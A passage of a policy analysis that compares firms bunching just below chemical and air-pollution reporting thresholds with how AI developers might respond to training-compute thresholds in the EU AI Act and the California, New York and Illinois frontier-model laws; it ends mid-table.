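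A plant that drops below the threshold also no longer has to plan for accidents. A cold store that cuts its ammonia from 11,000 pounds to 9,900 keeps 90 percent of the hazard and can drop the entire prevention program. That probably leaves its neighbors less safe, whereas a cut to 3,000 pounds would probably make them safer even without a plan. The plants most likely to bunch just below a threshold are therefore the ones whose cuts do the least for safety. They still have a general legal duty to operate safely, and EPA has used information requests to ask some New England facilities with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia whether they have reviewed their hazards.

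On March 23, 2016, an ammonia leak at one such plant, Stavis Seafoods in Boston, killed an employee and closed nearby streets, according to EHS Today's *No Thrills on Blueberry Hill*. OSHA had previously cited the company over ammonia. Metroforensics (2016), a blog that reposted news coverage of the leak, says those violations "were later cleared" because the amount on site was below the threshold for OSHA's process safety rule. The company paid $15,750 for other violations.

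After the leak, EPA's inspectors and an outside refrigeration expert found "numerous dangerous conditions" in the company's handling of ammonia, according to a copy of the enforcement record published by AI Analytics. EPA based its order on the general duty, which is consistent with a stock below 10,000 pounds, although the quantity at the time of the leak is uncertain. SeafoodSource's *Stavis Seafoods to pay USD 700,000 settlement related to deadly ammonia leak* (2018) reports that the company agreed that year to pay $700,000 for violations of several environmental laws. Nothing indicates that Stavis had cut its stock to avoid a rule, and it may never have held more than 10,000 pounds.

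Such accidents are hard to count because facilities below the thresholds don't report them to the RMP. Covered facilities have about 100 reportable accidents a year, according to EPA's 2023 analysis, or about one for every 117 facilities. If the 273 facilities that cut their stocks in 2004 and 2005 had accidents at the same rate, about two a year would be missing from EPA's count.

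## Pollution programs where both sides of the threshold can be seen

Plants below a TRI or RMP threshold don't have to file, so a cluster of them would not show up in the federal records. In some other pollution programs, regulators first collect a number for each plant or site, then use it to decide which rules apply. Their records cover both sides of the threshold, and economists have seen bunching in them directly. The two best examples are air pollution permits and the scores that Massachusetts used to rank chemical spills.

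### Potential to emit

Under the Clean Air Act, a "major source" is a plant that emits, or could emit, at least a threshold amount of a pollutant per year. The usual threshold is 100 tons, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies...* (2024). For hazardous pollutants, it is 10 tons of any one or 25 tons of all combined. Thresholds for ordinary pollutants are lower in places where the air is already bad.

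Most plants are classified by their potential to emit, which is the most they could release in a year under their design and permit limits. Engineers calculate it unit by unit before a plant is built or altered, much as an AI developer can estimate the compute for a training run in advance.

If a plant could emit enough to count as a major source, its owner can accept a permit that restricts the plant's hours, output or fuel, or requires pollution controls. The plant then becomes a "synthetic minor" source. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021) gives the example of a new plant that could emit 150 tons a year and accepts a limit of 95. In 2019 the United States had 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major ones.

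Threshold avoidance is therefore an ordinary part of air permitting. A synthetic minor source has agreed to a limit that keeps it out of the major-source program, whereas an RMP deregistration may mean only that a plant closed. The count of synthetic minor sources doesn't show how many are just below a threshold, because it also includes plants with limits as low as 30 tons.

EPA labels synthetic minor sources "SM-80" if their limits are between 80 and 100 percent of the threshold, and it expects state and local agencies to inspect them at least every five years. The agency for the Los Angeles area gave the Inspector General a list of 219 plants with limits at half the threshold or more, of which 109 were at 80 percent or more. That is modestly more than the 88 or so expected if the limits were spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. The list is also unreliable. The local agency denies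 that the 109 plants are SM-80 sources, and an EPA database listed 41 of them as closed, although the agency had inspected some of these plants years after they supposedly shut.

Texas doesn't track SM-80 sources, so the auditors had to search individual files for them. They found 18 possible cases in 167 files, and the state has more than 66,000 permitted minor sources. Records from below the threshold may exist but be hard for researchers to use.

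### Bunching at 10, 25 and 100 tons

Ozaltun and colleagues assembled permit data for 46,348 facilities in nine states. Most facilities appear in several years, for a total of 426,968 facility-year observations. Nearly half of the data come from Illinois, and another third from Louisiana and Kentucky. For each facility, they use the pollutant whose potential to emit is highest relative to its threshold. The threshold is 100 tons for 82 percent of the data, 25 tons for 15 percent and 10 tons for 2 percent. The two lower thresholds apply in places with bad air and are separate from the thresholds for hazardous pollutants.

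The facilities bunch below all three thresholds, and the count just below each one comes from actual permits.

The three thresholds also help distinguish a response to the rules from a preference for round numbers. Facilities in the 25-ton areas bunch at 25 tons, which a general preference for permits just under 100 tons wouldn't explain. The check isn't complete, because 10 and 25 are also fairly round. A formal test showing that facilities facing a 100-ton threshold don't cluster at 25 would strengthen it.

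Owners have good reasons to stay below the major-source threshold. A major source may have to meet tighter technology standards and renew its permit more often, and in areas with bad air it may have to pay other plants to cut their pollution before it can expand. Ozaltun and colleagues find that major sources also face more enforcement, by about 0.5 standard deviations on an index that combines inspections, certifications, violations and penalties.

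That difference doesn't show exactly what would happen to a minor source if it crossed the threshold. Some of it comes from duties that only major sources have, such as certifying their compliance every year. The plants on the two sides also differ, because those that could easily get below the threshold have already done so. But an owner deciding whether to accept a limit would see the same difference, which is an obvious motive for bunching.

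### Lower potential, same pollution

A plant can lower its potential to emit without polluting less. Suppose a generating plant would release 110 tons a year if it ran all 8,760 hours, but it runs for only 1,600 hours and releases 20 tons. If the owner accepts a limit of 7,800 hours, the plant's potential to emit falls to 98 tons and it becomes a minor source. It still releases 20 tons, because it already runs for far fewer hours than the limit allows.

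The data suggest that many plants have this much slack, since actual emissions near the thresholds average roughly a fifth of potential to emit. Ozaltun and colleagues describe their result as large firms shrinking to avoid regulation, but the permits alone can't show whether a firm reduced its output or only its legal maximum. The team has matched the permits to confidential Census records on output, which may show which of these happened.

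The ratio of actual to potential emissions can also help detect false estimates. If consultants understated potential emissions for plants near the threshold, the ratio would be unusually high just below it. Ozaltun and colleagues plot the ratio on both sides of the threshold but don't report an estimate of any jump. The jump would probably be small. If half of the plants just below the threshold had understated their potential emissions by 10 percent, the average ratio there would rise only from 20 to about 21 percent.

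Audits of permits give more reason for doubt. The EPA Office of Inspector General reviewed 523 limits for 16 natural gas facilities in Colorado and Oklahoma and found that 96 had too little documentation for auditors to check. For 55 limits, the permits didn't require enough monitoring to show that pollution controls worked as well as the permits assumed.

These assumptions can decide a plant's status. If a plant produces 1,900 tons of fumes a year and burns off 95 percent, it releases 95 tons and is a minor source. If the burner destroys only 90 percent, the plant releases 190 tons. In 20 cases, the permits relied on controls being at least 95 percent effective but gave no evidence for it. The audit covered one industry in two states, and neither state is in Ozaltun and colleagues' data, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among the facilities they studied.

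### The gap above 100 tons

Ozaltun and colleagues also fit a model to the facilities with a 100-ton threshold. It is a version of the notch model in which a major source pays a fixed cost and also a higher cost for each ton. If everyone chose exactly, the number of facilities at potential to emit *P* would be proportional to

- *P*^(γ−1) below 100 tons
- zero between 100 tons and *P*ᵣ
- *T*·*P*^(γ−1) above *P*ᵣ

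with the missing facilities piled up at the threshold. Here γ sets how quickly large facilities become rarer, *P*ᵣ is the smallest size worth choosing for a major source, and *T* captures the effect of the higher cost per ton.

The estimate of *P*ᵣ is 123.6 tons (standard error 1.6), so in the model no owner would choose a level between 100 and about 124 tons.

The facilities at the threshold would otherwise have been spread over a much wider range than 100 to 124 tons. The estimates of *T* (0.867) and γ (−0.517) together imply that major sources have about 24 percent less potential to emit than they would under the minor-source rules. The owner who is just willing to run a 124-ton major source would therefore have chosen about 163 tons if the lighter rules had applied at every size. In the model, every facility that would have been between 100 and 163 tons under those rules moves down to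 the threshold. The same estimates imply that the number of facilities bunched at the threshold is about four times the number that would be between 90 and 100 tons anyway.

Real permits include facilities between 100 and 124 tons, so the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 8 percent. The noise helps the curve fit the data but is hard to take literally, because it implies that half of the owners who aim for the threshold end up above it, and a real owner can see the number before signing the permit. Some of the facilities in the gap probably belong to owners who didn't know they could accept a limit, or for whom a limit would have been too costly. If inattention is as common here as it was among the Pakistani taxpayers, the model's cost estimates, which are inferred from the gap, may be wrong.

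The bunching is the most reliable of these results. All of them come from slides dated September 2025, and in August 2026 Shapiro's website still listed the project as work in progress. In the slides, the implied cost of pollution controls is roughly $400 a ton for nitrogen oxides and $3,000 a ton for fine particles and dust. For volatile organic compounds, it is about $1,000 on one slide, with a question mark, and $1,822 on another. Ozaltun and colleagues label these calibrations preliminary. They had not yet released their estimates of what would happen if the threshold moved or if all plants faced the same rules.

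### Looking for a before and after

The permit data would be more convincing with a comparison from before the threshold existed or after it changed. A recent rule change for hazardous air pollutants may provide one. Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026) explains that since January 2, 2026, any major source of these pollutants can again reclassify and face less stringent standards, after Congress voided a 2024 rule that had restricted this. If plants that couldn't reclassify under the 2024 rule now accept limits just below 10 or 25 tons, the timing would be evidence that the threshold caused them to do so.

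Plants in California reported their greenhouse gas emissions both before and after the state began charging for them, so the two periods can be compared. Under the state's cap-and-trade system, only plants that emit more than 25,000 tons a year have to buy permits. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou 2024, unpublished) compares the distributions of plant emissions in 2011 and 2013 and finds a cluster below 25,000 tons in 2013 but not in 2011. A formal test finds a break at the threshold in several later years, including 2015 and 2017, and none before the regulation.

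However, the cluster disappears from the 2013 data when Oumarou keeps only the plants that were already in the data in 2011. He concludes that new firms can choose cleaner technology from the start, while existing ones find it too expensive to change. That is plausible, but some plants that were new to the data may have already been operating. If the state had extended reporting to smaller plants at about the same time, most of the additions would have been below 25,000 tons and would have produced a jump at the threshold even if no one was avoiding it. The share of plants below the threshold rose by more than 10 percentage points in a single year, 2012, which seems fast for a change in technology. The plants' opening dates would help settle the question.

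### Spill scores from paid assessors

Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, studied a threshold based on a score that depends much more on judgment. In Massachusetts, whoever is responsible for an oil or chemical spill must hire a licensed contractor to assess the site. From 1993 to early 2014, the contractor scored the site on a state worksheet, with points for factors such as the chemical's toxicity, the chance of human exposure and the distance to drinking water. A site with 350 points or more went into Tier I, which brought closer state oversight. A lower score normally put it in Tier II, which had cheaper permits and less chance of public meetings.

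The contractor had reasons to keep the score low. The same firm often assessed and cleaned up a site for a fixed price, so it kept whatever it saved on the cleanup. Marion and West also found contractors who advertised their past success in getting sites into Tier II.

The data cover 11,347 sites, with an average score of 250. Scores just below 350 are more than three times as common as scores just above it. The break is even sharper at 550 points, where the state begins to oversee the cleanup directly, although few sites score that high.

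To estimate how many scores had moved, Marion and West fitted a log-normal curve to the sites away from the threshold. They tried leaving out different ranges around 350. Among the ranges where the excess mass below the threshold matched the missing mass above it, they kept the one whose curve best predicted held-back data. The curve puts about 760 sites, or 6.69 percent, between 350 and 399 points. Contractors had moved 40 percent of these (with a standard error of about 3 percentage points), or about 300 sites, below 350. Without these moves, Tier I would have had over 20 percent more sites.

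These figures depend on the log-normal shape. Marion and West chose it because the more usual polynomial fitted much worse and gave implausible ranges. But a threefold drop at exactly 350 would be hard to fit with any smooth curve of reasonable shape.

The worksheet contains better evidence of intent. Its last part let the contractor add or subtract up to 50 points for unusual conditions at the site. Contractors subtracted points at only 5.4 percent of all sites, but at nearly a quarter of those that ended up between 330 and 349. None of the 90 sites that scored 350 to 359 had a deduction. Contractors seem to have deducted points near the threshold mainly when doing so would change the site's tier. Removing the adjustments and changing nothing else would put 13 percent more sites in Tier I, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the scores that had moved. Abolishing this part of the worksheet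 would probably have had a smaller effect, because contractors could have shaded their other answers instead.

The contractor's corrections were almost always downward. We would expect corrections in both directions if the contractor had been fixing a worksheet that was too harsh on some sites.

### Who lives near the downgraded sites

A lower score seems to lead to a worse cleanup. Sites just above the threshold were 31 percentage points more likely than those just below it to reach the state's highest standard, "no significant risk", and 20 points less likely to end with land-use restrictions, which can leave some of the pollution in the ground. Closer oversight may not explain the whole difference, because owners who wanted a cheap cleanup also had the most reason to want a low score, so their sites would be more common just below 350.

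The downgraded sites were disproportionately in poorer and less white neighborhoods. Marion and West split the state's sites into halves by the characteristics of the surrounding census tract, then estimated the share of scores in each half that contractors had moved.

| Neighborhood characteristic | Below the median | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | 54% | 28% |
| Home values | 47% | 30% |
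| White share of population | 54% | 28% |
| Share of adults with some college | 55% | 24% |

Each percentage is a share of the sites that should have scored in a range just above 350. That range extends to 397 points in poorer neighborhoods but only to 383 in richer ones, which complicates the comparison. The gap is also clear as a share of all sites, since contractors moved 3.0 percent of those in the poorer half and 1.5 percent of those in the richer half.

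The worksheet gave no points for income or property values. One explanation is that a thorough cleanup adds less to the price of land in a poor neighborhood, so the owner gains more from avoiding it. Better-educated residents may also watch a cleanup more closely. When Marion and West included race, education, income, and home values together, only race and education still predicted which sites near the threshold would score above it. They warn against reading much into this because the four are closely correlated.

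In 2014 the state replaced the points with a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pollution threatens drinking water. The share of sites in Tier I rose from 11 percent the year before to 25 percent. The reform changed the criteria as well as the contractor's discretion, so the increase doesn't measure how much manipulation there had been. The gaps in income, home values and education between neighborhoods in the two tiers narrowed after the reform, but the racial gap did not.

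The same problem occurs outside Massachusetts. Marion and West cite research by Esther Duflo and colleagues on factories in India, where private auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In a field experiment, auditors with stronger incentives to tell the truth manipulated fewer readings, and the factories polluted less.

### How well these cases stand in for TRI and RMP

Both cases involve experts whose clients want a low number, but an air permit also limits what the plant can do afterwards. A plant with a limit of 95 tons breaks the law if it releases 105, even if the limit is hard to check. A spill score of 345 describes pollution already in the ground. It places no limit on later conduct, and the contractor can lower it without changing the site. Bunching in permits can therefore reflect real cuts, spare capacity that the owner has agreed not to use, or optimistic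 engineering estimates, while bunching in spill scores comes almost entirely from how contractors filled in the form.

Potential to emit is the better guide to the RMP because both programs regulate a maximum, which a plant can often lower while giving up little. An owner who accepts a permit limit on an ammonia tank that is never full gives up as little as the owner of the generator did. Given the air permits, some plants probably do this, especially since trade publications recommend it.

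The major-source results don't show how many plants stay just below the RMP thresholds. Major-source rules can require expensive equipment, while the RMP mostly requires planning, training and paperwork from a small user of ammonia or chlorine. The notch model predicts a smaller response when there is less to avoid, so the range of 100 to 163 tons can't be converted into an equivalent range in pounds of ammonia. A plant that keeps chlorine in one-ton containers also has fewer quantities to choose from than an engineer setting a limit on operating hours.

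The TRI is less like the air permits because it counts what a plant actually used during the year. A plant that used 10,800 pounds of solvent can't get below 10,000 by promising not to run at night. It has to use less next year or count this year's use differently, and the spill scores are more relevant to the second option. A TRI facility does its own calculation, so it has at least as much reason as a paid contractor to prefer a low number. But it has less room to produce one, because solvent invoices are easier to check than an opinion about groundwater, and the facility itself is liable for the penalty for failing to file when required.

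The contractors' use of deductions suggests where to look for this in chemical records. A TRI calculation requires some judgment, for example about the concentration of a chemical in a mixture or whether a use counts as processing. An inspector could review the worksheets of plants that reported nothing and compare the choices made by plants that calculated 9,800 pounds with those made by plants that calculated 6,000. If favorable assumptions were much more common at 9,800, plants would probably be using them to stay below the threshold.

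## How AI laws count training compute

AI developers, like TRI facilities, calculate for themselves whether they are over a legal threshold. They calculate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", the format computers normally use for fractions. The American state laws also count operations on whole numbers, so a developer can't get below their thresholds by training in integer arithmetic.

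### Two ways to estimate it

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. For each token, it does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which are the numbers that training changes. The usual estimate is therefore

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

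6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is just under the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵. The same model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves the total unchanged. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* includes only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, half as much as the smaller model above.

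A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both methods. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40 percent of that speed for 26 days, the total is again about 9 × 10²⁴. At 45 percent it is 1.01 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A developer that hasn't measured the speed carefully could therefore choose which side of the threshold its estimate falls on, much as the gas plants in Colorado and Oklahoma relied on an assumption about how well their burners worked. A regulator that knows the number of parameters and tokens can check the hardware estimate against the formula.

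### Where the thresholds are

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with "systemic risk". The provider can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the class. The Commission can also change the threshold, but a copy of the act at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10²⁵ FLOP in early September 2026.

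The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for deciding which models are general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples of smaller models, which came from universities and research non-profits, weren't typical of what the law should cover. The threshold is only indicative; for example, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose.

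California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "frontier models" as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the main European threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its headquarters.

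| Law | Threshold | Models above it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | General-purpose, if they generate language, images or video | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Frontier | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Frontier | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Frontier | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

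The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is older than these laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above it to the federal government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that combined the same threshold with a condition that the computing cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047*.

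New York first passed a law with a similar cost test and then rewrote the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still attributes the $100 million test to New York, but according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, the rewritten law defines a frontier model by compute alone.

Levi and colleagues also note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind, so a developer deciding whether to plan around the 10²⁶ threshold can't be sure how long it will last.

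### Planned, unfinished and abandoned runs

A TRI facility adds up its pounds after the year has ended, but AI developers have to estimate their compute in advance. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have to send the notice long before the run ends.

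California's law, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a developer that has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. The bill that rewrote New York's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model but has no clause about intent, so a developer halfway through a large run has a better argument in Illinois that it hasn't yet crossed the threshold.

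These definitions leave some cases open, such as a training run that a developer planned to take above the threshold but stopped below it. For example, a developer might plan a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but end it at 9 × 10²⁵ because the model has stopped improving. Such cases may matter little in practice, because many of the duties begin only when a developer releases a frontier model.

A developer that plans to train a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations can exceed its plan, whereas a plant must stay within its air permit. The developer takes on the duties if training crosses 10²⁶ operations.

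### Fine-tuning and synthetic data

Developers do much of their work on a model after the main training run, called pre-training. They fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. All three state laws add the compute used in this later training to the compute used in pre-training.

The European count is broader than the state laws' count. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, it includes the compute used for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and "synthetic data generation" (using a model to write training text). The state laws don't mention synthetic data.

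The difference can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In the invented example below, the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model first uses an older model of the same size to write 3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. Writing each token takes only the two operations per parameter for prediction, so this adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Activity | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | EU count | State count, if it omits synthetic data |
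|---|---|---|---|
| Writing synthetic text | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pre-training | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10.1 | 10.1 | 9.5 |

This model is over the EU threshold and far below the American one. If every number were ten times larger, the count under state law would be 9.5 × 10²⁵, and the developer could claim to be below 10²⁶.

The gap also gives developers a reason to relabel their work. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and the developer trains it on the results. A developer could instead have the model write the answers first, save the best ones, and call them synthetic data. The two methods might use nearly the same amount of compute, but reinforcement learning plainly counts toward the state thresholds, while part of the synthetic data method may not. The TRI's separate totals create a similar opportunity.

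According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's earlier text covered models that a developer made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The larger model had to be a frontier model, and the computing had to cost more than $5 million. The bill that replaced this text has no such clause in its definition of a frontier model.

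### Changing another firm's model

Many companies start from a model that somebody else trained. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

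This rule creates another threshold that differs for each model. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a company can use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without becoming the provider. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any model above the main threshold would have a limit at least that high, so a company gains nothing by not knowing the original compute. It may gain from a high estimate, since each extra 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the estimate allows another 10²⁴ FLOP of changes.

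For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model past the one-third threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

The state laws are less clear about fine-tuning. They count the original run as well as later changes, so a company that fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations has a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used or intends to use, which suggests that a company doesn't take on a frontier developer's duties by doing a small amount of fine-tuning. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls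 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but fine-tuning isn't on that list. California's vetoed bill would have settled the question with a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning.

### Who checks the calculation

A provider that notifies the Commission must include its compute estimate and method, so European regulators can check the calculation for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. They may also be able to examine some models below that threshold, because providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt under certain conditions. If the AI Office asked for compute estimates for models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, it could look for bunching directly, which EPA can't do with the TRI.

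The states have no such lower tier. A developer at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations files nothing, and Illinois's independent auditors will audit only large developers already over the threshold. Nobody routinely checks the calculations of a developer that has concluded it is under, so the state records will leave out developers below the threshold, just as the RMP files leave out facilities below theirs. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which models those definitions cover.

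### What crossing brings

In the EU, the provider of any general-purpose model must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Crossing the threshold adds more duties for an open-source developer, because it also loses its exemption from the documentation duties.

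The states divide frontier developers into two groups by revenue. Both groups must publish a short transparency report when they release a frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

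The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires large developers in New York to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a yearly version and splits the program's costs among its large developers. If the program cost $2 million and five companies qualified, each might pay around $400,000.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In Illinois it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same penalties as Illinois, down from $10 million and $30 million in an earlier text of its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue.

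EPA has published estimates of what its chemical rules cost, but comparable figures for crossing a compute threshold are hard to find. In a hypothetical example, if a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, costs about $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. A compliance team that costs $3 million a year would add 22 percent to the cost of the smaller run and 2 percent to the cost of the larger one. Even if the duties cost the same at both thresholds, a developer near the European one would have more reason to care about them.

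The added cost is smaller for a developer that would do some of the work anyway. California's Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing risk plans voluntarily, and a developer can meet the transparency requirement with the model documentation it normally releases. A company that offers its models in Europe will also have faced the EU's evaluation duties, which begin at a tenth of the compute. Once a developer has written a plan for its first frontier model, complying for the second costs less, just as a plant's second TRI form costs less than its first.

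### How revenue changes who is affected

California's bill originally set the revenue test at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). New York, which had defined large developers by their spending on compute, later switched to the same $500 million revenue test. The EU's threshold has no revenue test. The table shows how the rules would apply to four invented developers that offer their models in Europe and all three states.

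| Developer's revenue | Largest model (FLOP) | EU duties | State duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 9 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose only | None |
| $20 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | Systemic risk | Basic |
| $2 billion | 5 × 10²⁵ | Systemic risk | None |
| $2 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Systemic risk | Full |

For the developer with $20 million in revenue, crossing 10²⁶ adds little more than a duty to publish a web page and report incidents. In California and Illinois, the civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large developers, and Davis Polk describes New York's enforcement in similar terms. The company with $2 billion in revenue faces a substantial increase in obligations at 10²⁶, but it can also most easily afford them.

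The revenue test is also a notch. A company with a frontier model whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million takes on the full duties the next year, even if it trains nothing new. Moving the model to a subsidiary doesn't avoid this, because the test combines the revenue of all companies under common control. But the test doesn't count money from independent investors, so a laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train one of the largest models in the world, yet have only the basic duties as long as it sold very little.

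## What the chemical evidence predicts for AI training runs, and what the record shows

A developer that plans a training run slightly above a compute threshold faces much the same choice as a plant that would use slightly more than 10,000 pounds of solvent. It can take on the legal duties, at a fixed cost *F*, or it can use less. Let *T* be the threshold, *C\** the training compute the developer would choose if there were no threshold, and *V* the value it expects from the finished AI model. Shrinking the run to *T* loses roughly

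(*a*/2)·*V*·(ln(*C\**/*T*))²

where *a* measures how much the model's value depends on compute. The formula uses a logarithm because what matters in training is the proportional change, so doubling a small run helps about as much as doubling a large one. Small cuts lose very little because a developer with a sensible budget stops at the point where more compute barely pays for itself. The developer shrinks the run as long as

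ln(*C\**/*T*) < √(2*F*/(*aV*))

In an invented example, *V* is $100 million, *a* is 0.5 and *F* is $1 million. The square root is then 0.2, so the developer shrinks any run planned at between 1 and e^0.2 (about 1.22) times the threshold. Shrinking a run planned at 1.1 times the threshold loses about $230,000 of value but avoids $1 million in costs. Shrinking one planned at twice the threshold would lose $12 million, so the developer keeps the planned size and accepts the duties.

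The cutoff depends on how large the duties are compared with the model's value. The table gives the cutoff as a multiple of the threshold, with *a* still at 0.5.

| Value of the model | Duties cost $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.56 | 2.17 | 4.11 |
| $100 million | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.88 |
| $1 billion | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.22 |

Bunching should therefore come from developers that are close to a threshold and whose models are worth relatively little. A company planning a billion-dollar model at three times the threshold would lose about $300 million by shrinking it to below the threshold, far more than any plausible compliance bill. A developer with one model over the threshold also has little reason to keep the next one under, because it has already paid most of *F*.

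This suggests that bunching is more likely at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP than at the American threshold of 10²⁶. The European threshold has no revenue test, so a small company that crosses it takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk. At the American threshold, small companies have few duties to avoid, and large companies' models are mostly too valuable to shrink.

In Ozaltun and colleagues' model of air permits, plants moved down to the threshold from as far as 1.63 times above it. For AI developers to respond that strongly in this example, the duties would have to cost about 6 percent of the AI model's value, or $60 million for a model worth $1 billion.

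Room for judgment in the count, which the Massachusetts spill assessors used freely, could widen the range. If a developer can choose assumptions that lower its estimate by a factor of 1.1, it can record a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 10²⁵ without changing the run. It would then shrink runs planned at up to 1.34 times the threshold instead of 1.22. A low value of *a* could also widen the range. A developer that has found another way to improve its model loses less by cutting training compute, and at *a* = 0.05 the 1.22 becomes 1.88. Outsiders can't observe *a*, just as they can't observe how much a plant needs its solvent.

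### How long a developer stays near a threshold

A plant may use about the same amount of a chemical every year, so one cut can keep the plant out of a program for decades. Training compute grows too fast for one cut to last that long. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI compute. At that rate, a developer planning a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be planning one above 10²⁵ in about 50 days, and one of 1.22 × 10²⁵ about 45 days later.

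For the $100 million model, a developer that held its runs at the threshold while its plans kept growing would soon give up far more than the $1 million it saved.

| Months after plans reach the threshold | Planned run, as a multiple of the threshold | Loss from staying at the threshold |
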